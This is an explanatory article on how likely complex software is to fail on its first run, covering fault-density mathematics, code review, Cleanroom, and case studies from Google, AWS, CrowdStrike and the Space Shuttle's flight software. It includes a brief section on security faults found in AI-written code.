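# How likely a complex program is to surprise its makers on first run, and how far safety-critical practice lowers the odds

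## What counts as unexpected behaviour on a first run

Software reliability engineering is the study of how often programs behave in ways their makers didn't intend, and what makes this rarer. Engineers count mistakes in code, record what goes wrong in service, and use both to try to predict how a new program will behave. These predictions matter most when nobody can repeat or undo a program's first use, as with the software that steers a rocket.

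In a 2012 online exchange about advanced AI, one participant guessed that the chance of a complex program doing something its makers did not anticipate when it first runs is close to 100%. No single percentage can describe that chance, because the same program may be almost certain to misbehave the first time a programmer runs it and very unlikely to misbehave the first time a customer does. It may also contain dozens of mistakes and still get through its first year without anyone encountering one.

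### Three meanings of "first run"

"First run" can mean three different events. The first is the initial execution, when a programmer runs code that nobody has yet tried. Only the programmer's own reading has removed any mistakes, and for anything longer than a page or two a surprise of some kind is close to certain. The second is the first fully assembled test, when all the parts run together, often in a simulator. The programmers have usually tried the parts separately and fixed what they found, but mismatches between parts can still show up for the first time. The third is the first real use, such as the first flight, the first patient or the first paying customer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard set of definitions published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, separates development from use just before this third event, at the decision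 that the system has passed its acceptance tests.

The odds of a surprise fall as testing proceeds because the most troublesome mistakes are usually found and repaired first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that a mistake triggered by many inputs tends to show up before one triggered by few. Most of the mistakes left at the first real use therefore cause trouble only rarely. The odds don't always fall, though, because a repair can introduce a worse mistake, and tests help only to the extent that they imitate the conditions of use. If a team skips the test of the assembled system, its launch carries the higher odds of a surprise that the first simulator run should have carried.

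The date of a first run can be ambiguous, because part of a program may not run until well after release. On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks customers' requests against their quotas, and released it region by region. According to the incident report quoted in Willison (2025), the part that later failed never ran during this release, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. Such a change arrived on 12 June, and customers' requests began to fail. The updated program had been in live use for two weeks, but the faulty part was running for the first time.

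### Faults, failures and an alarm clock

An iPhone alarm bug illustrates the terms "fault", "failure" and "latent fault". On 1 and 2 January 2011, iPhone alarms set to ring once did not go off. According to International Business Times' *Apple wakes up to iPhone alarm glitch on New Year's*, Apple acknowledged the problem and told customers that repeating alarms would still work and that all alarms would work properly from 3 January. The mistake in the program was a fault, and each alarm that did not go off was a failure. In the weeks before, when alarms still rang on time and nobody had noticed the mistake, it was a latent fault.

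A clock can also go wrong when its code is correct. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *The stupidity of smart devices*, described a bedside clock whose chip was programmed to end daylight saving time on the last Sunday in October, which was then the rule. A 2005 law moved the date to the first Sunday in November, but the clock kept going back an hour on the old date. The code still did what its makers had specified, but the specification was now wrong. This is a requirement fault, and comparing the code with its written requirements would not reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases by judging failure against the system's purpose rather than its specification. They accept that people may then recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

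When an input triggers a fault, part of the program enters a wrong internal state. This causes a failure only if it affects the program's external behaviour. Often it does not, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. Avižienis and colleagues write that most faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they depend on combinations of internal state and external requests that are rare and hard to reproduce.

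AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes one of these. Amazon's cloud division ran several independent copies of a program that kept a database service's network addresses up to date. Before installing its list of addresses, each copy checked once that the list was newer than the one in place. On 19 October 2025 one copy ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old list over the new one, and the clean-up then deleted that list too, leaving the service with no addresses. Customers could not connect to it normally for almost three hours, and resulting problems in other services lasted into the next afternoon. Apart from the delay, each step was routine, and the outage occurred only because they all happened in that order.

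### From the number of faults to the chance of a failure

A program that receives the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Some computer scientists conclude from this that probabilities should not be used to describe its failures. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) questions that inference. Littlewood attributes the uncertainty to how the program is used. An input may be certain to trigger a fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive.

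Two short formulas then separate the chance that a program contains a fault from the chance that it fails. Let d be the fault density, in faults per thousand lines of code, and L the program's length in thousands of lines. The expected number of faults is dL. If every line has the same small chance of carrying a fault, independently of the others, the program is free of faults with probability e^(−dL), where e is about 2.718. So:

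chance of at least one fault = 1 − e^(−dL)

Now suppose that the program has n faults, and that each has a probability q of causing a failure in a given run. The run escapes any one fault with probability 1 − q and escapes all of them with probability (1 − q)^n. For small q that is very nearly e^(−nq), which gives:

chance of failure in that run ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and 5 faults per thousand lines, a round number for illustration, since measured densities vary a good deal. Then dL is 5 × 10 = 50, and the chance that the program has no faults is e^(−50), or about one in 5 × 10^21. The program almost certainly contains faults, but its chance of failing in a given run depends on how often they cause trouble. If each of the 50 faults causes trouble once in 100 runs, nq is 0.5 and the chance of failure is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. If each causes trouble once in 10,000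 runs, nq is 0.005 and the chance is about 0.5%, even though the program has the same number of faults.

| How often each of the 50 faults causes a failure | Chance of failure in one run | Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| once in 100 runs | 39% | nearly 100% |
| once in 1,000 runs | 4.9% | 99% |
| once in 10,000 runs | 0.5% | 39% |
| once in 1,000,000 runs | 0.005% | 0.5% |

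The last column assumes that the runs are independent and that nobody repairs anything between them. It also applies to a product with many buyers, because each buyer's first use is a separate first run. If a million people install the program on the same day and each has a 0.5% chance of a failure, about 5,000 of them will have one. The maker can therefore be sure of some failures that day, even though any one customer probably won't have one.

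Both formulas rest on assumptions that don't hold for real programs. For example, faults cluster. If programs of some kind average one fault each, the first formula gives a 63% chance that any one of them is faulty. But if one program in ten has ten faults and the rest have none, only 10% are faulty. Clustering matters a lot when the expected number of faults is one or two, as the most careful projects hope, but hardly at all when it is 50.

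Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause trouble. Littlewood reproduces figures that the IBM researcher Edward Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running, while a fraction of one per cent would each appear about every 19 months. The second formula still holds if q is the average over all faults and no single fault is very frequent, but a few faults then determine that average. On Adams's figures for the first product in the table, repairing the rarest third of the faults would lower the failure rate by less than 1%. Repairing the most frequent 2% would lower it by about two thirds, so the number of faults removed is a poor guide to how much safer a program has become.

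The assumption of independence can also fail when many faults or many machines share a trigger. If all 50 faults in the example were triggered by the same event, and that event came once in 100 runs, the chance of failure would drop from 39% to 1%, but all 50 faults would appear in the same run. Gower (2024) reported in *February 29* that card terminals at petrol stations across New Zealand stopped working for more than ten hours on 29 February 2024. Several competing brands used terminals from the same supplier, whose software could not handle the leap day. One station owner said that the system had arrived only the year before. The fault did not show for months and then stopped the terminals at all these stations on the same day, whereas the formula, using the four-year average chance of one in 1,461 per day, would have predicted occasional failures spread through the calendar.

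### Surprise, failure and harm

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), the software developer Stephen Wolfram argued that a program can be faulty only relative to a separate description of what it should do. His examples are Turing machines, simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape. One of them correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62 but returns 72 when given 63. Someone who wanted an adding machine would call this a failure, while someone exploring what tiny machines can do would call it a discovery.

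Wolfram goes further and argues that any program worth running must be able to surprise, since people who could foresee everything it would do could write down the answer without running it. This is right about outputs but proves less about failures, because a programmer can know that a program will put a million names in alphabetical order without knowing the resulting list in advance. Wolfram accepts that some properties of a program's behaviour stay predictable when the details do not. A useful question about a first run is whether the output has those predictable properties, since an unfamiliar output that has them is not a failure.

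Some failures surprise users but not the manufacturer. In the autumn of 2010, before the New Year alarm failure, iPhone alarms in several countries rang an hour early or late when the clocks changed. Apple had known of the fault since late September, according to reports that Elmer-DeWitt cited, and had planned a fix for its next software version.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Avižienis and colleagues grade them from minor, where the harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where it is orders of magnitude larger. They define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, so an unreliable system can be safe. The chance of serious harm in a run is the chance of a failure times the chance that a failure is serious. Suppose the program that fails in 39% of runs does serious harm in one failure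 out of a thousand. Its chance of serious harm is then about one in 2,500 per run. A program that fails in only 0.5% of runs, but catastrophically each time, is almost thirteen times as likely to do serious harm.

### Base rates and reference classes

None of these quantities is known for a program that has not yet run, so forecasters estimate them from programs that have. A base rate is the share of past cases in which an event happened, and those past cases are the reference class. If 12 of 100 comparable systems failed in their first real use, the base rate is 12%, and without other information that is a sensible forecast for the next one.

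It is unclear which programs count as "comparable". A new release of an alarm clock program belongs to the class of all software updates, the class of updates from that company, and the class of programs that calculate with dates, and the failure rates of these classes may differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it affect both the frequency account of probability and its main rivals, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so calling a forecast a personal judgement does not remove the problem.

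A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but holds fewer past cases, so its base rate is less certain. The description of the class should also include the conditions of use. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. The event being counted should be defined just as carefully. First flights of new rockets are a natural class for a new rocket's software, but many of those rockets failed because of an engine or a valve, and counting them all would overstate the part that software played. A program of a new kind has no narrow class, so its forecasters have to choose among wider ones that resemble it only in some respects.

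## Fault counts in ordinary software and what code review removes, 1970s to 2026

Working programmers make roughly one mistake in every eight lines of new code. That figure comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course that Watts Humphrey designed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers on the course write a series of programs and log every fault, along with the stages at which they made and found it. Across more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers, the average was 120.8 faults per thousand lines. The best 10% of developers averaged 28.9, and the best 1% averaged 11.2.

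A mistake counted as a fault if it survived the stage in which the programmer made it, so a typing slip counted if the compiler caught it but not if the programmer corrected it straight away. (A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.) Rod (2021), who taught the course, doubted how well the figures apply to industry, because they describe individuals writing fairly small programs and leave out any effects of scale or teamwork.

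The compiler catches many of these faults before the first run. InformIT's *Toward Zero Defect Programming* quotes an estimate by Humphrey that about 50 faults per thousand lines remain after compilation, and about 10 after the programmer's own tests. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes a 996-line program of Humphrey's that filled 30 printed pages, or about 33 lines a page. At 50 faults per thousand lines, the chance that a page contains at least one fault when it first runs is 1 − e^(−1.65), or 81%, and for two pages it is 96%.

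Estimates for software that has reached its customers are lower but vary widely. InformIT lists one estimate of 4 or 5 faults per thousand lines and another of 10 to 50. Dr. Dobb's gives about 7.5 for organisations with the least disciplined methods and about 1 for the most disciplined. Individual projects vary even more. *Methodology for Software Reliability Prediction* (McCall, Randall and colleagues, 1987) analysed 59 systems with more than 5 million lines of code for the US Air Force and found that the worst programs had 390 times the fault density of the best. Within a system, about 80% of the faults typically sit in 20% of the modules, while around half the modules have none. An average over all software therefore predicts the faults in any one program poorly, and a team's own record is a better guide.

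### Cleanroom and the first execution

Most projects don't count faults until a separate test team takes over, after programmers have run their own code in private and fixed what went wrong. Cleanroom, a method that IBM developed in the 1980s, removed this private stage. Programmers wrote a precise specification, designed the program in small steps and reasoned as a team to show that each step met the specification, but they were not allowed to run the code. A separate team ran it for the first time, using tests that imitated expected use, and counted every fault from then on. The Cleanroom figures are therefore the closest on record to a fault count for a program's actual first run.

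Linger's 1993 paper *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* reported from 0 to 5.1 faults per thousand lines in individual projects, with an average of 3.3 over more than half a million lines.

| Project | Lines of code | Faults per thousand lines, from first execution |
|---|---|---|
| IBM system software, first part | 600 | 0 |
| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1,820 | 0 |
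| IBM image component | 3,500 | 0.9 |
| IBM printer application, first part | 6,700 | 5.1 |
| IBM helicopter avionics | 33,000 | 2.3 |
| IBM tool for restructuring COBOL programs | 52,000 new | 3.4 |
| IBM system product | 107,000 | 2.6 |
| NASA satellite control, second and third projects | 170,000 | 4.2 |

The Software Technology Support Center's later *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995) gives a weighted average of 2.3 faults per thousand lines at first run, across 17 projects with nearly a million lines in total. Code from ordinary projects has 25 to 35 or more. Even at 2.3, a 1,000-line program has a 90% chance of containing at least one fault, and a 10,000-line program is practically certain to. The two programs in which testers found no faults were the two shortest.

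These averages hide differences between products and between components of the same product. Testers found 274 faults in the 107,000-line product, where an industry average of 30 per thousand lines would have meant 3,210. In the first 16,000 lines they found 43, all in three of the eight components. The other five passed every test, and some testers worried that they were doing something wrong.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method. Linger founded and managed IBM's centre for spreading Cleanroom, and the comparison is with an industry average, not a second team building the same product. The 107,000-line product came from a newly formed team of about 50 people, nearly all of them new to Cleanroom, so unusual talent is not an obvious explanation. The counts include only the faults that testing found, though customer reports suggest that few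 were left in some products. The COBOL tool, for example, had seven minor faults in its first three years of use.

### From inspection meetings to reviews of single changes

Code review means that people read a program to look for faults. In 1976 Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, turned it into a formal procedure at IBM. An inspection team usually had four members: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator from an unrelated project. They inspected the detailed design first and then, once it compiled, the code. A design inspection had five steps, and a code inspection left out the first of them:

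1. The designer gives the team an overview.
2. Each member studies the material alone, along with lists of the kinds of fault that recent inspections found most often.
3. The team meets, and a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the material piece by piece, covering every branch. Members interrupt when they see a fault. The moderator records it and the reading goes on, because the meeting is for finding faults and not for solving them.
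4. The author fixes everything on the list.
5. The moderator checks the fixes, and calls a complete new inspection if more than 5% of the material has changed.

Fagan suggested inspecting about 150 lines of code an hour for systems programming, in sessions of no more than two hours because tired teams found fewer faults. He defined an error as any condition that caused a malfunction or kept the program from producing the expected or specified results. That definition includes some requirement faults, which inspectors can catch if one of them knows what the customer expected.

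The best-known result comes from a business application of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 faults per thousand statements and testing found another 8. Acceptance tests and six months of use found no more, so inspections accounted for 82% of the known faults. About half of the faults found by inspection were logic errors, mostly missing logic rather than wrong logic.

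The 82% is an upper limit, because the total leaves out any faults that nobody had yet found. It is also hard to generalise from. In an experiment where participants applied three methods to the same reliable program, Fagan's inspection did better than the other two, but no method found more than half of the known faults. The participants' task was harder than Aetna's, because the program had few easy faults left.

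Most teams now review each change separately. A programmer submits a change, automated tests run on it, and one or two colleagues read the altered lines and leave comments. The programmer revises the change until a reviewer approves it, and it then joins the shared code. There is usually no meeting, no assigned reader and no set pace, so Fagan's percentages may not apply to this kind of review.

Evidence on modern code review comes mainly from project histories. In three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, components in which few changes were reviewed were estimated to have up to two more faults after release, and components with little reviewer participation up to five more. These associations may not be causal, because a team in a hurry may both skip reviews and write worse code, and statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences.

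Experiments give better evidence of cause because the experimenter decides who uses which method on which program, though the programs are small and the participants know they are being watched. Fagan's own comparison falls between observational studies and experiments. Inspected code had 38% fewer faults in later testing than code reviewed in less formal walk-throughs, but Fagan didn't assign the two methods at random.

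Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, used data from 92 engineers on Humphrey's course who used a checklist to review their own work before compiling or testing it. Their design reviews caught 53% of the design faults that they eventually found, and their code reviews caught 62% of the coding faults. The engineers logged each fault that the reviews removed, but tests might have caught some of these faults later, so the logs can't be used to estimate how many more faults the finished programs would have had without any review.

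### The barrier model

To estimate what remains after several stages of checking, engineers use what Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, call a barrier model. Each stage of development adds faults, and each check removes a fraction of those that reach it. Let R be the number of faults that one stage adds per thousand lines, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the fractions that the later checks remove. The number left from that stage is then:

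R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …

The number of faults in the finished program is the sum of the results for requirement, design and coding faults. Each kind needs its own fractions, because a test that is good at catching coding faults may be poor at catching requirement faults. For example, a review that only compares code with its specification has a D of zero for requirement faults.

Vallespir and Nichols supply numbers for a worked example. Their engineers made about 47 of every 100 faults while designing and 53 while coding.

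| After this step | Design faults left | Coding faults left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | 27.0 | – | 27.0 |
| Writing the code | 23.4 | 53.0 | 76.4 |
| Code review | 20.1 | 25.9 | 46.0 |
| Compiling | 19.1 | 18.7 | 37.8 |
| The programmer's own tests | 9.6 | 9.3 | 18.9 |

Code review, one of the five steps, removes 51% of coding faults, which reduces 53 faults to about 26. Together, the five steps leave 19 of every 100 faults. At Humphrey's average of 120.8 faults per thousand lines, about 23 per thousand lines would remain, which is within the range of 10 to 30 that InformIT quotes for code at that point.

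The last row depends on an assumption. Nobody knew how many faults the final tests had missed, so Vallespir and Nichols assumed that these tests catch half of the faults that reach them. They also cite an industry estimate of about 30%. With that figure, the estimate from the same logs rises from 19 surviving faults in 100 to about 35, because the programs must have contained more faults to begin with. This matters little for their main argument, which is that reviews save time.

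The fraction of faults that reviews catch also varies between organisations. Bloomfield and Guerra reconstructed the history of a safety-critical program of about 1,500 lines from the company's quality records. Design and code reviews had caught at most about 30% of the faults present, compared with 70% to 90% in most published figures for high-integrity projects. The reviews may have been less rigorous, or faults in real-time software may be harder to find by reading. If two successive reviews each catch 80% of the faults that reach them, 4% remain; if each catches 30%, 49% remain, about twelve times as many. A forecast that uses published fractions can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

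Bloomfield and Guerra wanted the number of remaining faults, N, in order to put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and that engineers remove it the first time it does. The chance that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so on average it contributes λe^(−λT) to the failure rate at that point. This is largest when λ is 1/T, and the largest value is 1/(eT). N faults together can contribute no more than:

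N / (eT)

With 23 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the ceiling on the failure rate is 23 ÷ 2,718, or about one failure in 118 hours. The true rate may be much lower. But the ceiling rises without limit as the hours of use approach zero, so the formula gives no useful limit for the first hour.

### Checks that miss the same faults

Multiplying the fractions together assumes that the second check finds the same share of the faults the first one missed as it would of all the faults. It usually finds a smaller share, because faults that escape one check tend to be harder to find.

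Suppose that two checks each find 70% of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 or 9% of the faults survive both. If the second check misses exactly the faults that the first one missed, 30% survive and the second check has achieved nothing. A more realistic case lies in between. Let half the faults be easy, so that each check finds 95% of them, and half be hard, so that each check finds 45%. Each check still finds 70% overall, but the share that survives both is now:

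½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² = 15%

In general, two equally good checks leave a fraction of faults equal to the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults, here 0.09 + 0.0625. The error from assuming independence grows with each added check. Five independent checks would leave 0.24% of the faults, but with this mixture they leave 2.5%, ten times as many, and nearly all of those are hard ones. A different kind of check that makes the hard faults easier to see is then more useful than more of the same kind.

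The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an extreme case of shared misses. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates describing new threats. In February 2024 the company released a version that could inspect a new type of activity. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. The tests and the first updates that used the new type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July an update required a specific value there. The program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows on about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

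CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked each update before release. It passed this one because it too was written for 21 inputs. Months of trouble-free use added little assurance, since no earlier update had triggered the fault. The company also sent such updates to all its customers at once, so the crash could not appear first on a small group of machines.

Google released the code behind its June 2025 outage gradually, but the faulty part did not run until after the release, when a policy change with blank fields arrived. The code could not handle blank fields, so it crashed, and it crashed in every region because Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds. Google later concluded that a switch keeping the new feature off by default would have exposed the fault in an earlier test environment. In the barrier model, the gradual release had a D of zero for this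 fault, though it may have worked for others.

### How often changes fail, and code written by AI

Few companies publish fault densities today. A more common measure is the change failure rate, the share of changes to live software that cause a failure needing immediate repair or reversal. It is close to a first-run figure, since each release is the first real use of the changed code. The main source is DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build software. Its 2024 report sorted teams into four groups by delivery performance, with change failure rates of 5%, 20%, 10% and 40% from best to worst. The second group ranked above the third despite its higher failure rate because it released faster, and DORA weighed speed as well as stability.

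These are respondents' own estimates, and they mix one-line corrections with large new features. Even with a 5% failure rate, a team that makes 20 independent changes has a 64% chance that at least one of them fails. Teams accept this risk because they can usually reverse a bad change in minutes.

DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that greater use of AI went with more software delivered but also less stable releases. This is again an association, and the instability could come from larger or more frequent changes as well as from worse code.

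Studies that test AI-written code directly give a clearer picture of security faults. BaxBench, published in 2025 by researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere, tested language models on writing 392 small server programs. The best model produced working code in about 60% of cases, and the researchers could break into around half of the programs that worked. SusVibes, published later that year by a group led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, used 200 tasks from real open-source projects. An AI agent's code worked in 61% of cases, but it both worked and was secure in only 10.5%. The group chose tasks on which human programmers had once introduced a security fault, so the result doesn't mean that people would have done better. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact percentages are dated.

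In both studies, much of the code passed functional tests but still contained faults that those tests did not cover. AI is increasingly used to review code as well as write it. If the same model writes a program, its tests and its review, a misunderstanding in the program is likely to recur in the tests and review, so the fractions in the barrier model can't be multiplied as if the checks were independent.

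Pass rates also leave out how much harm a fault does. In *It's time to be right*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, predicted that the frequency and severity of faults will limit the usefulness of AI agents more than the agents' abilities will, and called for benchmarks that record how severe failures are. Some current tests count ten attempts as a success if one of them succeeds, even if the other nine were wrong in ways that a user would not notice until later.

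## The Space Shuttle's flight software, 1981 to 2011

If the Space Shuttle's software had issued a wrong steering command at the worst moment of the climb, the crew would have had 0.4 seconds to switch to another program before they lost the vehicle. Most of the Shuttle's systems had no manual controls that bypassed the computers. The first orbital flight, in April 1981, carried two astronauts, so a failure in the software's first real use could have killed them.

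IBM won the contract for the main flight program in 1974. The program later grew to about 420,000 lines, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Because IBM and NASA recorded its faults for three decades and published much of what they learned, it is the best-documented case of how very carefully developed software performs on its first run.

### How IBM built and checked the program

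IBM set up two groups under separate senior managers. One wrote the code, and the other, almost as large, checked it as if nobody had tested it before. Spector and Gifford published interviews with the IBM team in 1984 as *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*. For the first flight, about 50 people spent two years testing the guidance, navigation and control functions alone, with about 1,000 test cases.

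At first the checkers worked only from the requirements and did not read the code. Later they began to read it after drafting their tests. The departments that did this found more than half of the faults by reading, which cost less than running tests. Formal inspections became rigorous only in the few years before the interviews, so much of the code on the first flight was probably written before then.

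When someone found a fault, the team did four things:

1. They removed it.
2. They identified its root cause.
3. They changed the step in the process that had let it through.
4. They searched the rest of the program for similar faults.

In the barrier model, the third step raises the fraction of such faults that later checks will catch.

Three kinds of simulator supported this work. IBM connected real flight computers to mainframes that simulated the Shuttle, a NASA laboratory added the vehicle's other electronics, and astronauts trained in a replica cockpit. Jack Clemons, who managed IBM's team, said the instructors there invented emergencies that nobody at IBM would have thought of. NASA tested each version for another six to nine months after delivery.

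Even so, test time was scarce before the first flight. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, recalled checking a procedure that needed 18 hours on the test computers. He had three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks. The requirements also changed more than 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight, according to a column in Communications of the ACM.

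In flight, four computers ran identical copies of the program. This protected the crew if a computer broke down, but a fault in the program could stop all four. In 1976 NASA therefore decided to load a fifth computer with a backup program that a different company, Rockwell, wrote separately. The astronauts could switch to it by pressing a button but could not switch back. Rockwell worked from the same requirements as IBM, so the backup offered little protection against a fault in the requirements.

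### The launch attempt of 10 April 1981

About 20 minutes before the planned first launch, engineers started the backup program and could not synchronise it with the main one. They suspected the backup because the main program had been running for 30 hours without obvious trouble. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, Garman (1981), deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explained why the fault was in the main program.

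The first computer to start had to choose a starting time for its repeating tasks that matched the vehicle's telemetry system, so it needed the current time. The four computers could not each read a clock, because tiny differences between their readings might have led them to act on different cycles. Instead, they used the time of the next scheduled task, which was identical on all four. Only the first computer could use a real clock, and it did so if its list of scheduled tasks was empty.

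In 1978, a change to another part of the start-up sequence added a 50-millisecond delay. The delay put an entry in the list, so the computer used a time slightly in the future as the current time. This did no harm until 1979, when programmers lengthened the delay to 80 milliseconds to fix a different problem. From then on, if the computer started during a particular 15-millisecond window in any second, it calculated a starting time that appeared to have already passed. The operating system then moved the start to the next cycle. There was a 1 in 67 chance of this each time someone turned on the first computer.

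Nearly all tasks then ran one cycle late, but a few, including the one that collected commands from the ground, ran on time. The backup followed the main program's data traffic and ignored any channel on which data arrived unexpectedly, so it stopped using two of the four groups of channels that carried flight data.

Tests had missed the fault for several reasons. The second change came late in the test programme. To save time, most simulations began from a saved state instead of a full start-up. The fault could appear only with accurate telemetry equipment or with both programs running together, and even then it appeared only once in 67 starts, so a team would have needed about 200 full start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing it. Garman reports that one laboratory apparently encountered it about four months before the flight, but a problem that disappears on the next attempt is easy to blame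 on the test equipment.

Engineers established that the misalignment could arise only at start-up and that they could check for it, so they restarted the computers and launched on 12 April with the program unchanged. They worked out the full cause only when the Shuttle was in orbit. Once engineers knew what to look for, the test was easy. After the Shuttle had flown, a NASA laboratory spent eight hours turning computers on and off, and the fault appeared on the 75th run.

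The odds of 1 in 67 apply only to this fault. Garman did not consider it dangerous in flight, and the fault would have had almost no visible effect without the backup. The backup had made the whole system more complex, and people on the project still argued about whether it had improved reliability.

Another surprise emerged after the flight, when analysis showed that the data IBM had received for shaping the climb would not have allowed a proper return to the launch site if an engine had failed. Tony Macina of IBM did not count this as a software fault because the program had used the data correctly, but it was one under a definition that includes requirement faults.

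### The fault that froze four computers

A fuel spill delayed the second flight, and its crew went back to the simulator in Houston. On 30 September 1981, all four main computers froze while the crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain after a simulated loss of all three main engines. The crew switched to the backup after ten seconds, about the longest that IBM's staff thought a crew could wait during a real climb.

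The fault was in a routine that controlled fuel dumping. The routine took several passes to finish and used a counter to select the code for each pass. If it stopped partway and restarted, nothing reset the counter, so the computer could jump into unrelated code and corrupt its own status record. After that it logged the same error every 345 microseconds and did nothing else. Four computers running the same code on the same data did this at the same time.

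Orr and Clemons both describe a routine that restarted without resetting its counter, but they differ on what triggered the fault. Orr writes that the third engine had to fail between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, while Clemons recalled that the crew had stopped an earlier fuel dump. The Shuttle's first flight had carried this fault. Orr puts the chance of triggering it on that flight at less than 1 in 240, using NASA's later estimate of the chance of fatal engine failures as an upper limit.

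Clemons's team had already seen three or four milder faults of this kind. Three recent graduates studied the reports and, in a week and a half, wrote seven questions to ask about any routine that takes several passes. In a trial, reviewers who used the questions found every known fault of this kind but also raised some false alarms. The whole team then applied the questions to the entire program and found 17 more faults. Only one was serious. If the countdown had paused, it could have disabled safety checks on the booster rockets during the climb.

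The search still missed at least one similar fault, which IBM found in March 1986. If a second engine failed just as the computers were rearranging fuel valves, the steering jets could lose their fuel. Orr believes someone looked at the relevant variable in 1981 but explained it away because the requirements for switching between emergency procedures were confusing. Orr lists 24 flights that carried the fault. If the jets had lost their fuel on any of them, the backup program could not have saved the vehicle, since it would have had no fuel for the jets either.

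### Faults found before and after Challenger

Before the first flight, engineers confirmed 2,764 error reports as faults in the 16 main versions that IBM released for testing and training. They did not record how serious each fault was. A 1986 analysis found that about 1 in 50 of the later faults in the ascent and landing software could have killed the crew. Orr applies that rate to the 2,764 early faults and estimates that roughly 55 of them could have done so. Some of the early faults were in other parts of the program, but Orr also thinks that dangerous faults were more common in early versions.

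This checking missed many faults. When the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 faults that people would find over the next 25 years. One in 50 of these would be about six, and a search before flights resumed in September 1988 found five that had been present on flights and could have caused the loss of a crew. The table lists them after the fault from 1981.

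| Found | What would have triggered it | Orr's odds | On the first flight? | Could the backup have taken over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | Third engine fails about a second after the second | Less than 1 in 240 | Yes | Yes |
| March 1986 | Second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of a change of fuel valves | Less than 1 in 240 | Yes | No |
| April 1986 | Crew types an invalid number during ascent or landing | About 1 in 1,000 | No | Yes |
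| July 1986 | Engines stop early, within a narrow range of speeds | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes | If the vehicle was still recoverable |
| October 1986 | Data error while computers exchange tasks | 1 in 18, given a particular hardware failure | No | Yes |
| April 1988 | Engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes | If the crew noticed in time |

The software on the first flight therefore contained at least four potentially fatal faults, none of which was triggered. Each could take effect only if one or more engines failed at a particular moment. Among the faults discovered after flights resumed in 1988, Orr lists none of this severity that had flown.

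Among the faults in Orr's account that reached a launch attempt, the one most likely to occur came from changes made after the first flight. On 26 June 1984 the computers stopped the launch of a new Shuttle, Discovery, six seconds before lift-off. Discovery's software could upset the timing between the "arm" and "fire" commands that released the boosters and fuel tank, and Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. IBM noticed the problem in July but expected the hardware to work anyway. A hardware test in late August, within hours of the next launch attempt, showed that it would not, and NASA delayed the flight for two days to correct the program.

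Even small changes could be dangerous. In 1982 programmers made a fixed limit of 0.05 g adjustable between missions. The requirements and the program used different units, so the program received 1.61 instead of 0.05. IBM had inspected this very simple change but not tested it. An astronaut training session exposed the fault before the flight.

### The risk in hindsight and what managers believed

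Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to work out what the risks had been at earlier points in the programme. Orr quotes the results:

| Risk per flight | First flight, 1981 | Near the end, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of crew and vehicle, from any cause | 1 in 12 | 1 in 90 |
| Loss from a software failure during ascent | 1 in 600 | 1 in 4,400 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the total in both columns. The figure of 1 in 600 includes the chance that the ejection seats, which only the early flights had, also fail to save the crew. The chance of a catastrophic software failure was therefore higher, for example 1 in 300 if the seats would have worked half the time. These numbers come from a model, whereas the first-flight failure rates of other rockets come from counting launches. No Shuttle was lost to a software failure, so the software estimates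 are hard to check.

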